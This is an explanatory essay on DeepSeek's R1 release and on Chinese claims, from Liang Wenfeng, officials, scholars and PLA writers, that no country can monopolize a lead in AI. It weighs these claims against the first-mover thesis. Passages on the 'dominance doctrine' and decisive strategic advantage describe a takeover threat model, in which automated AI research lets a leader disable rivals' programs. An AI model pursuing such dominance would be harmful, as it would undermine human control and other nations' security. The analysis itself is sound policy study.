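# DeepSeek and the Chinese argument that no country can monopolize a lead in AI

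## DeepSeek's January 2025 release and the argument built on it

DeepSeek is a Chinese company in Hangzhou that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 20 January 2025 it released a model named R1 and put its trained parameters online for anyone to download. DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed as well as o1, a model from the American company OpenAI. One week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value in a day.

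Chinese founders, officials and scholars have since used the episode to argue that no country can keep a lead in AI for long, because labs can train models cheaply, publish them openly and copy one another fast. Part of that argument is a response to the belief, held by many people in Washington and Silicon Valley, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, would gain a decisive advantage over the others.

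### Compute, chips and weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model's output is good. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Labs run these operations on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. American labs rely on GPUs from Nvidia. A lab with more or better chips can train a bigger model or train the same model for longer.

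The Biden administration used export controls, which are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad, to keep the most advanced GPUs out of China. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary by Yasir Atalan for the Washington think tank CSIS, described the conventional wisdom of the time. American firms' enormous compute budgets were thought to give the United States a decisive edge at the frontier, the set of the most capable models at a given moment. The controls were meant to preserve that edge.

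OpenAI keeps the weights of its GPT models private and sells access to the models. Developers of open-weights models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them.

### What R1 was

R1 is a reasoning model: before its final answer it generates a long chain of intermediate steps, in which it may check a result or try a different approach. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explained how the company trained it. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general language model with 671 billion parameters, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model generated 16 answers to each problem. Simple rules scored every answer for correctness and format, and the training algorithm then compared each score with the others in its group:

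$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$. If an answer scores above its group's average, $A_i$ is positive and training makes such answers more likely, while answers that score below the average become less likely. The older standard method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. Comparing answers within a group makes that second model unnecessary, which saves memory and computation.

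At this stage DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its chains of reasoning grew steadily longer. The answers from this first version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. Further rounds of training, some on examples in a more conversational style, fixed most of these problems and produced R1, which scored 79.8% on the same competition. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and that it was not much better than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering because they had done little of the new training in that area.

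They concluded that a good base model already has most of the potential for reasoning, and that a lab needs hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute to bring it out. Another lab could therefore copy the method from the paper as well as the model from the download page. (Compute is still on the list of ingredients, which tends to drop out of popular accounts.)

DeepSeek released R1 on generous terms. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) put the code and weights under the MIT License, a short permissive license that allows commercial use and modification. It also explicitly allowed customers to train other models on R1's output, a practice known as distillation. DeepSeek had already done some of this itself, and released six smaller models trained on R1's answers alongside R1. It charged $2.19 per million tokens of output for paid access to the model, a token being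 a word or a fragment of one. The company's press release, which Geopolitechs reproduced in English in *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, announced the model and the open weights together.

R1 matched o1, but Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, pointed out that OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a few weeks before R1 came out. They judged that, among publicly known systems, the best Chinese model was still a generation behind the best American one.

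### Why markets reacted

Investors responded a week later, on Monday 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell 17%. NBC DFW reported this as the biggest one-day loss of value for any American company up to then. Fortune (2025) also reported falls of over 19% for the chip designer Broadcom, more than 15% for the US-listed shares of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, and nearly 8% for TSMC's supplier ASML.

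Michael Froman explained the reasoning behind the sell-off in his introduction to the expert comments in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek seemed to have nearly matched the best American products using mostly less advanced chips and at a fraction of the cost, though analysts disputed its cost claims from the start. If it had, perhaps Nvidia and the rest of the American AI industry were overvalued.

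Prices recovered part of the loss within the week, and the inference was doubtful anyway. Atalan expected demand for GPUs to grow, because cheaper training would draw more projects into the market. Economists call this Jevons' paradox. When people can use a resource more efficiently, they often end up using more of it. The crash is good evidence of what investors feared about future chip sales, but it is hardly evidence of which country will hold power over which. Much of the commentary that followed mixed the two subjects.

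### The thesis that the argument opposes

The first-mover thesis takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more precisely, as the leader having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

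Readers disagreed from the beginning about whether history offers an example of a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace (2014), one participant proposed the Manhattan Project, arguing that the United States could have used its first atomic bombs to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42 and would have survived the loss of a few cities. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

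Policy writers kept the conclusion but were often less careful about the condition. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher whose essays were widely read, wrote that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". In November of that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) with the support of all 12 members. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal included multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a defense priority rating for the supplies they would need.

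US leaders have continued to speak of winning in AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). In September 2026, President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

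These writers define the finish line of the AI race differently. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give the decisive advantage. The Commission described a race to AGI, but it defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which other authors would already count as superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues set a lower bar for AGI, about the level of the most competent people on most cognitive tasks, and add that superintelligence may follow soon after. Policy documents that claim the first country to reach AGI will dominate usually assume that superintelligence will follow quickly.

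*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the full reasoning, which it calls the dominance doctrine. According to the doctrine, AI systems will at some point be able to do most of the work of AI research. Progress will then depend on the quality of the systems a country already has, so even a slight lead will grow at an increasing rate. The leader will use its AI to develop new weapons and defenses, and will eventually be able to disable its rivals and shut down their AI programs with little loss to itself.

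### The argument in six steps

Against this, the argument that grew up around DeepSeek runs as follows.

1. Efficient training lets a lab with little compute come near the frontier.
2. Open weights spread what a lab has built to everyone else.
3. Followers reproduce each advance within months.
4. So any lead is narrow and temporary.
5. A narrow, temporary lead cannot be turned into lasting dominance.
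6. So the first to reach AGI gains no decisive advantage.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction, since few Chinese authors state every step. The early reaction in China stopped well short of step 6. Adam Segal, one of the experts the Council on Foreign Relations consulted that January, found much national pride and many executives praising DeepSeek as proof of Chinese inventiveness under export controls. He found nobody claiming that the competition was over, and he noted long-term worries about access to chips. That mood fits step 1 but has little bearing on what would happen if somebody built AGI.

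Numbering the steps also helps separate three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that AI *should not* be under the control of one country. This is a moral and political demand, and it isn't in the list. A person can make this demand while fearing that a monopoly is entirely possible, and the demand is more urgent if it is. The second claim, that AI *cannot* be under the control of one country, is roughly step 4. The third, that being first would not be decisive, is step 6.

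R1 supports the early steps, to different degrees. It is a direct example of step 1, as far as DeepSeek's account of its own resources is accurate. Sebastian Elbaum, another of the Council's experts, thought the shortage of top chips had itself pushed the company's engineers into clever economies, such as low-level programming to get around the limited bandwidth of the hardware they had. For step 2 there is the license, and there is what came after it: Hugging Face, in *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, traced much of China's growth in open models during 2025 back to R1. (Hugging Face runs the website where DeepSeek published the weights.)

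The evidence for step 3 is thinner. R1 followed o1 quickly, and Michael Horowitz, also writing for the Council, inferred from DeepSeek's use of existing models that first-mover advantages "for this generation of AI models may be limited". His inference covers only that generation, and one quick follower does not establish how fast followers will be next time. Step 4 is a claim about every lead, including leads in systems that do not exist yet.

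Step 6 depends on step 5, and the DeepSeek case does not establish step 5. A short lead might become a lasting one if AI systems took over AI research, so that a gap of a few months contained more and more progress. The leader might also use threats or force to stop the rival program before it caught up, as in the last stage of the dominance doctrine. In that case step 3 would fail too, since it assumes that followers remain free to follow. R1 tests neither possibility, because OpenAI's o1 did not automate OpenAI's research and nobody used it to prevent DeepSeek from training a competitor. DeepSeek caught up with a product that had given OpenAI no lasting power, so we cannot infer from this case how much a lead of the same few months would matter at the threshold of AGI.

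Step 5 may still be true. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), if advanced AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Step 6 could also be true for reasons unrelated to imitation. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. But these arguments depend on how technology spreads and how deterrence works, and a cheap, open reasoning model adds little support for them.

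The gap at step 5 explains how American readers could draw such different conclusions from the same release. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, accepted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had come close to American models in some respects, and wanted tighter controls as a result. In a passage that 404 Media quoted, he wrote that because AI systems may eventually help to make smarter AI systems, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He presented this only as a possibility, but that is enough to block the inference from step 4 to step 6.

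Goldstein and Salib also did not accept step 5, but they reached the opposite policy conclusion. They granted, for the sake of argument, that Chinese labs had caught up, but did not infer that winning the race no longer mattered. If AI progress feeds on itself, each addition to a lead is worth more than the one before, and the eventual winner may still dominate. With the two sides level, each now has a serious chance of losing. They therefore recommended that the two countries stop racing and build a joint laboratory, a proposal that makes sense only if being first could matter a great deal.

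## Liang Wenfeng's argument that technical barriers are temporary

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, rarely speaks in public. When R1 came out, he had given the media only two interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, an article carried by Fidelity. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on two texts: the second interview, from July 2024, and the transcript of a private meeting with investors in May 2026, which leaked two months later. In both, Liang argues that nobody can keep the advances or profits of AI to themselves for long, though he is mostly talking about companies.

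### The 2024 interview

Waves interviewed Liang six months before DeepSeek released R1. The company had recently released V2, a cheap open-weights model, and set off a price war among Chinese labs. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, translated the interview in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*.

V2 was cheap partly because of multi-head latent attention, a redesign that cut the model's memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the usual architecture needs. DeepSeek had published the method. The interviewer asked the obvious question: if competitors can copy it at once, where is the company's moat? (A moat, in business talk, is whatever keeps rivals from taking a company's customers.)

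Liang argued that for disruptive technologies, "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's moat as its team, whose members accumulate know-how and form an organization that can innovate again. He thought the company lost nothing by publishing, and that doing so earned it respect and attracted researchers, who enjoy seeing others build on their work.

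Later the interviewer reminded Liang of an earlier remark that technology has no absolute secrets. Liang agreed but added that replication takes time and money. For example, he said, anyone could in theory copy Nvidia's graphics cards, but a rival would have to build a team from scratch and then catch up with the next generation of the technology, "so the actual moat remains quite wide".

The Nvidia example complicates the slogan about secrets. On Liang's account, knowledge spreads much faster than the ability to produce more of it, and he counts on that ability to protect DeepSeek. But it should protect OpenAI too. A lab could lose each of its advantages within months and still be first to the next one. So the interview gives decent support to the claim that followers will reproduce any particular advance, but much less to the claim that the leader will be overtaken. Liang did doubt that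 OpenAI would always stay ahead ("OpenAI is not a god"), but he gave no further argument.

Liang also rejected following as a strategy. Many Chinese companies reasoned that a new generation of models would arrive every few months anyway, so they could copy the current one and concentrate on applications. They were applying step 3 of the argument to their business. Liang said the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation, not the one or two years people often cited, and that China would always be a follower unless that changed. He estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and learning less from their data doubled it again.

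Liang said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips. His argument against closed source gives no reason to expect this barrier to be temporary, because an export ban can't leak the way a secret can, and a government can tighten it at any time.

### The leaked transcript

The 2026 meeting accompanied DeepSeek's first outside fundraising. Tencent Tech's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, a selection of 118 of Liang's remarks, put the round at more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Liang contributed 20 billion yuan and Tencent 10 billion. Remarks from the meeting circulated for weeks before a Chinese outlet published 52 of them on 22 July in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). The outlet warned that some wording might differ from the original. A file with the full text spread online the same night.

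The news site Huxiu republished that text with a longer warning, in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026). The file dated the meeting 20 May. Speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI tool had tidied it, without marking the speakers. Names and figures might be wrong. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the document, and Huxiu had not heard the recording.

There is decent evidence that the meeting and its contents are real. Two reporters at National Business Daily, Li and Wen (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, asked institutions that had invested in DeepSeek, which confirmed that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. Tencent Tech belongs to one of the investors and published its selection without any such caveat. A weaker sign is that Liang's description of his profit margin roughly matches a theoretical figure of 545% that DeepSeek had published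 in early 2025, as the newsletter writer Linas pointed out. (A forger could have looked that up.)

HK01, a Hong Kong news site, reported that some people in China suspected the text spread so fast because financiers wanted publicity for DeepSeek's second funding round. That motive would explain the leak, but the text could still be true.

The transcript seems to be reasonable evidence of what Liang argued, but any point that depends on a single word needs care. In one sentence, the copy on the investment site Gelonghui has Liang describing open-sourcing as a concession to others, while in Huxiu's copy the same sentence is about *not* open-sourcing. The surrounding remarks only make sense with Gelonghui's version.

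### Why Liang thinks openness pays

Liang told the investors that AI differs from older software in the size of its market. An ordinary software company might have a market of a few billion dollars a year and could lose most of it by giving the product away. AI might eventually make up, say, 10% of GDP. He thought no company could keep that much for itself, because others would find ways to stop it.

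Liang's most quoted line, that whoever tries to monopolize AI's benefits will be discarded by history, comes from his explanation to people who had just bought shares in DeepSeek of why it would not maximize its profits. In the Chinese, the subject is "we," and Liang says that if we wanted to keep the 利益 (benefits or profits) to ourselves, history would certainly discard us.

He also described how a greedy company would lose. Suppose one company aims to take 5% of the world's GDP. A second that offers the same service and asks for only 1% will beat it, and a third that asks for 0.1% will beat the second. The process stops when somebody takes too little to survive. This is ordinary price competition, and it works only if each challenger's product is about as good as the last one's. Liang takes that largely for granted. His reason is that in the long run little separates the companies that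 build models: "the gap is only two things: time and cost", in the translation by The Low Down, a business newsletter. (Earlier in the meeting he had named user experience as a third.)

Liang thought these differences mattered. He put cost first and compared it to the batteries of the Chinese carmaker BYD. He said other companies with the same technology may still be unable to match the price, and he called that a barrier. He also said that arriving a few months earlier or later makes a difference.

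The pricing rule shows why he can afford to publish the weights. DeepSeek sets its prices so that new servers pay for themselves in ten months, which Liang equated with about six times the cost. (A server that earns steadily for five years and pays for itself in ten months does bring in six times its price.) Let $c$ be DeepSeek's cost of serving some quantity of tokens and $mc$ the price it charges. Another company downloads the same weights and can serve the same tokens at a cost of $kc$. It can undercut DeepSeek only if

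$$k < m$$

Liang suggested that $k$ might be about 20. At $m = 6$, the other company would lose money by matching DeepSeek's price, so openness costs DeepSeek no revenue. At $m = 100$, it could easily take DeepSeek's customers. These numbers are rough. Elsewhere in the talk, he put Alibaba's or Tencent's costs at only "several times" DeepSeek's, which might leave very little room.

The rule complicates step 2, the claim that open weights spread what a lab has built to everyone else. Liang can publish safely because most other companies cannot run the model as cheaply as he can. He said that the threshold for using the model well remains very high even if you open it and tell people everything. He also said that he would help competitors who failed to reproduce DeepSeek's work, and he may well have meant it, but his business case for openness still depends on a barrier that publishing the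 model does not remove.

In Gelonghui's text, Liang said that DeepSeek's strongest model *可能* ("may" or "probably") will be open too, because he could not see any necessary advantage in closing it. That judgment could change if closing a model became advantageous to DeepSeek. Many reports nevertheless presented his statement as a promise. ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) used the promise as a heading, and HK01 wrote that he had stated it clearly. He had been firmer in 2024, when he told Waves that the company would not switch to closed source.

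Beyond the financial argument, Liang described openness as part of the vision that holds DeepSeek together, and recalled staff cheering in the company chat when he cut one model's price to a quarter of what it had been. He said keeping the team together was the company's only core interest. If nobody left, he said, DeepSeek would certainly build AGI, and any other trouble would delay it by a year at most. He also saw the shortage of AI specialists as temporary, and expected training to solve it in two or three years, as it had for web engineers and airline pilots.

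In its most general form, Liang's argument is that obstacles delay a determined lab but do not stop it. This fits step 4, that any lead is temporary. It does not affect step 5, because he did not discuss how a year's delay might harm a country whose rival already had AGI.

### What he said about the American lead

When Liang said 这先发优势应该很快就没了, "this first-mover advantage should soon be gone", he was answering a question about whether Anthropic's recent lead over OpenAI would last. Quoted in a short excerpt, this is the sentence most likely to give the impression that he expects America's lead to disappear soon. He thought Anthropic's lead would not last because its advantage in coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) was smaller than people supposed, and perhaps half of his own staff preferred OpenAI. He expected OpenAI and Google to take turns moving up. All three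 companies are American, so the lead he was describing could change hands every few months without leaving the United States.

In Gelonghui's text of the same passage, Liang calls Anthropic's position 极端性, "extreme", which makes little sense as an answer. He almost certainly said the similar-sounding 阶段性, "temporary" or "limited to a phase".

Liang was much less confident when he compared China with the United States. He attributed the gap to computing resources and said it 目前看起来很难弥补, "at present looks very hard to close". He estimated that China was one to two years behind, and described cutting that to six or even three months as a goal. In 2024 he had said the real gap was in originality, but by 2026 he attributed even the differences in talent to the shortage of chips.

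Liang said China would probably become the world's largest producer of AI, and that its products might end up close to American ones in quality and systematically cheaper, as had already happened with many manufactured goods. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* interpreted him as saying that America would keep its advantage in capability for now, while China drove down the price of intelligence as a global "token factory".

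Liang came closest to a claim about monopoly and nations when he discussed OpenAI. He said it had believed from the start that it could monopolize the world, but that it would face many challengers, perhaps including Chinese companies willing to take less. He added that within China, too, somebody would always be willing to take even less. This is the undercutting argument again, and it implies that DeepSeek is as vulnerable as OpenAI.

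### From companies to countries

Liang's talk to the investors contains nothing about military power or about what a government could do with AGI. ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours. He did say that AI would speed up AI research, which, if anything, is a premise of the first-mover thesis. The Chinese state appears mainly as a source of money he cannot rely on: the government, he said, "won't give me a single cent". (Tencent Tech's list of investors does include a national AI investment fund, with 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the round.)

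Others turned this into an argument about national power, some of them well before the leak. The Fudan University philosopher Wang (2025), in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, wrote that DeepSeek's performance and its free, open models seemed to threaten both America's technological monopoly and the profits its investors hoped for. After the leak, a commentary on HK01, *美國與其爭吵為何沒留住楊植麟 不如想想梁文峰為何未去歐美留學*, contrasted Liang, who is willing to share, with American companies that it said keep their models closed to defend their country's technological hegemony.

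Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, went furthest in *胡锡进：梁文锋倾吐衷肠，甩出美国AI巨头好几条街！* (2026), accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting to take all of AI's gains, and Washington of wanting to use them to build a global hegemony. In his view, Chinese open models restrain that hegemony and help keep the balance on which world peace partly rests. He believed that Liang and Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, had never thought about these things and were simply following their moral intuitions.

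Liang's reasoning about companies does not extend to countries without an extra premise, which he does not supply. A company that charges too much loses customers to a cheaper rival, but a government that wants AI for weapons or intelligence work doesn't need customers. It can keep its best system for itself, and it would still have that system if a cheaper Chinese model came on the market. Governments can also slow their rivals in ways companies can't, such as the chip ban Liang complained about in 2024.

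## What Chinese officials, scholars and military writers mean by monopoly

Liang was talking about companies. When Chinese officials complain of monopoly in AI, they mostly mean government actions, particularly US limits on chip sales to China. Other Chinese writers have different concerns. The political scientist Di Dongsheng wants cheap Chinese models to win the markets that American companies hope to dominate, while some writers in the armed forces want China to build its own lead.

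Chinese arguments that nobody can monopolize AI do not amount to a shared view that it does not matter who reaches AGI first. The best-known official statements do not mention AGI, and two scholars at China's National Defense University, writing about AGI and war in the military's newspaper, leaned toward the view that it does matter.

### What officials say should not happen

Li Qiang, China's premier, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 with a short speech that named no country. According to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, he said that a few countries and companies held the key resources for AI. He warned that AI would become "an exclusive game" for a small number of countries and companies if "we engage in technological monopoly, controls and restrictions".

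Li listed monopoly alongside controls and restrictions, so he seems to have meant withholding technology rather than dominating a market by outselling rivals. He also spoke of a few countries, which would presumably include China. The people he claimed to speak for live in countries that have neither the chips nor the labs.

He would have had no need to give this warning if he had been convinced that cheap training and imitation always break up a lead.

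Two English reports from Chinese state media, CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025) and China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), included the offers of cooperation from Li's speech but left out his warning about monopoly. Bloomberg is not the only source for the warning's wording, though. Sobhan's *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025), written for the German broadcaster DW with material from two other news agencies, also has the phrase "exclusive game".

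According to CGTN, Li said that AI should become "an international public good". Economists call something a public good if its provider cannot stop anyone from using it, as with the light of a lighthouse. If AI were a public good in that sense, a monopoly would be impossible by definition, but Li said only that it should become one.

The conference's action plan, issued the same day, goes further in its wording. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as already an international public good. Its thirteen points call for governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers", build open-source communities across borders and help poorer countries get access to AI. These measures would be unnecessary if nobody could shut anyone else out, so here too the phrase "international public good" expresses a wish. The plan does not mention monopoly,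 AGI or military use.

The plan also calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" without defining *sensitive*, which leaves room for a large exception. American officials would count advanced chips as sensitive, and China could one day say the same of its own best models.

A year later Xi Jinping, China's leader, made the moral case to the same conference in person. He said on 17 July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He asked governments to prevent "new historical injustice in AI" and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a reference to American export controls. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and said China would enable 30 countries to use an AI weather-warning system. On the same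 day China's planning commission and other departments published a plan for cooperation in eight areas. These include better access to computing power and the promotion of open source, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Xi evidently takes advanced AI seriously. He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and called for measures to forestall "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, that this was his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI in particular. But Xi did not discuss AGI, how long a lead might last, or what the leading country could do to the others. Like Li's warning, the call to prevent a historical injustice implies that the injustice could happen.

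News reports of the speech worded it a little more strongly. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, paraphrased Xi as saying that no single country should dominate the AI industry, which is still a claim about what ought to happen. Fortune (2026) quoted a more combative line from a conference attendee named Chen, who said that China "will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology". This states an intention to prevent a monopoly, but doesn't claim that one is impossible.

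### The prediction that blockades fail

Wang Yi, the foreign minister, did make a prediction. He gave a press conference on 7 March 2025, about six weeks after DeepSeek released R1. As Mo (2025), in *No blockade, suppression strong enough to stop Chinese innovation, Wang says*, reported for China Daily, a journalist asked him about competition with the United States in science and technology after DeepSeek's emergence. (The journalist worked for the state broadcaster, according to CGTN's *Wang Yi on China-US tech war* (2025).)

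Wang replied, "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough; where there is suppression, there is innovation" (bilingual text in Sina Finance, 2025). He added that a "small yard, high fence", the American policy of tightly guarding a limited set of key technologies, could not hold back innovative thinking. He said that countries that cut supply chains would isolate themselves.

In Newsgd's *Wang Yi on scientific and technological innovation*, Wang cites as evidence a series of Chinese achievements that runs from atomic bombs, missiles and satellites through the space program and 5G to DeepSeek.

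China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, nineteen years after the United States. That example shows that a determined country can get past a blockade, but the argument built on DeepSeek depends on followers catching up within months, and Wang did not say how long a breakthrough takes.

Wang also made a stronger claim, that blockades cause breakthroughs. DeepSeek's clever ways of doing more with scarce chips give this some support. But Wang did not compare what Chinese labs achieved with what they would have achieved with all the chips they wanted, which we would need to know whether the controls helped Chinese AI on balance.

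In the same answer he said that science and technology should benefit everyone and that nobody should use them to put up an "iron curtain". This complaint would seem odd if the controls only made China stronger. The most charitable reading is probably that Wang thought the blockade was unfair and bound to fail, but could do a good deal of damage first. On that reading, he was not claiming that the controls had no effect.

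Commentators have repeated the prediction with less caution. In February 2025 CGTN published *US-China cooperation over AI will benefit the world*, which credited American restrictions with having "spurred game-changing innovations" in China. Peter T.C. Chang, who wrote the article, works at a research institute in Singapore, and CGTN noted that his views were not necessarily its own. The article is therefore evidence of what a state broadcaster was willing to publish rather than of what the government believes. Chang still considered the contest important, and he called the American attempt to dominate AI a race that could endanger humanity.

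The boldest wording comes from *US aims to dominate AI but China's open-source approach is unstoppable*, an editorial published on 28 July 2026 in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. Two new Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and a preview of Alibaba's latest Qwen model, prompted the editorial, which discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

"China's open-source AI is unstoppable", the editors wrote, because the models cost a fraction of what American companies charge, anyone with moderate skill can adapt them, and they are popular even in the United States. The editors granted that the most advanced American models still performed better overall, so by their own account Chinese models were spreading unstoppably even though American models led. Liang had told his investors to expect much the same.

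Chinese state media also claimed earlier in 2026 that the performance gap between Chinese and American models had "largely disappeared", DW reported. Even if that was accurate at the time, the gap could open again, and Wang's prediction holds only if it stays closed or closes again quickly every time.

### Di Dongsheng's plan for winning third countries

Di Dongsheng is a professor of international relations at Renmin University of China who often meets officials from the planning commission and the foreign ministry. In September 2025 he published an essay in one of the university's reports, and the newsletter Sinification translated the essay in full.

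Di wrote in *China's AI Strategy* that American companies hope general-purpose models will suddenly become godlike, while Chinese companies mostly build specialized systems for places such as mines, ports and hospitals, and look for paying customers from the start. DeepSeek is an exception because it also works on general AI, but Di emphasized that it and its Chinese peers publish their models. He thought that by doing so, China "is continuously thwarting the monopolistic ambitions of its American peers".

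This is monopoly in the ordinary commercial sense, and Di's remedy is to compete for the same customers. He compared it to Mao Zedong's civil-war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built up strength in the countryside before they attacked the cities. In Di's comparison, the countryside is every country other than China and the United States. He wanted the Chinese government to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many of these countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, including military systems. He also wanted it to accept losses if necessary to secure the markets early.

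Di reasoned that more than six billion people live outside the two countries, and that whichever side's AI collects data and revenue from most of them will improve faster. Better models should then attract more users, though he did not spell out this last step.

If the loop works, it produces a lasting lead. The first-mover thesis has the same structure, except that AI systems doing research take the place of customers. Di called control of the third countries' markets "the key to victory" in the long-term competition, so he can hardly have believed that every lead in AI is narrow and temporary. He objected to an American monopoly but seems to have been comfortable with a large Chinese advantage.

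The plan also has a gap, because a hospital in Brazil that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers need not send any data or money to China. Free weights may win goodwill, and perhaps customers for other products, but the data and cash flow that Di counted on would have to come mainly from services that Chinese companies run themselves.

Di described the first-mover thesis fairly, as the American hope that a self-improving AI would let its owner carry out a "dimension reduction strike", an expression from Liu Cixin's science fiction for an advanced civilization crushing a backward one. Di replied that such a system "may never arrive", and thought AI might keep getting closer to the goal without reaching it.

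That is a different claim from step 6. Di said that AGI may never be built. He did not say what would follow if it were, including whether a country with AGI would dominate the world.

He also gave little reason to believe it. Most of his evidence is that American AI companies, much like internet companies in 1999, had high valuations and poor prospects of profit. But he himself described the internet as a groundbreaking technology that enriched the United States, and said its most productive years could begin only after the hype had faded. A crash in AI shares would therefore be very weak evidence about whether AGI is possible.

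He judged the United States slightly ahead and called computing power the main field of the contest, where he expected China to go on the offensive within five years. He attributed China's strength in algorithms to an innate ethnic talent for mathematics, but offered no better evidence for this than photographs of Olympiad winners and AI research teams. He also seems to have expected the competition to have an outcome, since he worried that American salaries would lure away the best Chinese researchers, which "could ultimately decide the outcome".

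### What military writers say about AGI and being first

On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), published a full-page article about AGI by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, both of the National Defense University. DeepSeek had released R1 only the day before, so they were almost certainly not responding to it.

Rong and Hu (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, started from a common view that large models merely improve existing weapons. They thought AGI would be "entirely different", above all because it would accelerate scientific and technological progress, which is also the starting premise of the first-mover thesis.

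They expected AGI to favor attack over defense, because autonomous weapons would be fast and could operate in swarms. Striking first would then be the best defense, so each side would have more reason to fear the other, and war would become more likely.

Rong and Hu also expected AGI to spread. They wrote that it has a lower threshold for use than nuclear, biological or chemical technology and is "particularly prone to proliferation". People have drawn a similar conclusion from DeepSeek, but the prospect did not reassure Rong and Hu, who foresaw a new arms race in which countries would send immature AGI weapons onto the battlefield. They did not think proliferation would make the two sides equal. When opponents have unequal capabilities, they wrote, the weaker side "may have no opportunity to act at all".

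These two expectations are compatible, because a technology can eventually reach many countries and still leave them very unequal when a war begins. The argument built on DeepSeek goes from "everyone will have it" to "nobody will dominate" without accounting for this possibility.

Much of Rong and Hu's article consists of questions, such as whether simulations could settle a war before it started and whether small nations would still have a chance. They did not claim that whoever reaches AGI first will win. They also doubted that AGI would be the ultimate deterrent. They argued that the threat loses much of its force if people keep the authority to fire, but that handing over this authority would let machines decide who lives and who dies. Their closing advice was to learn to cooperate with AGI and to guard against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike".

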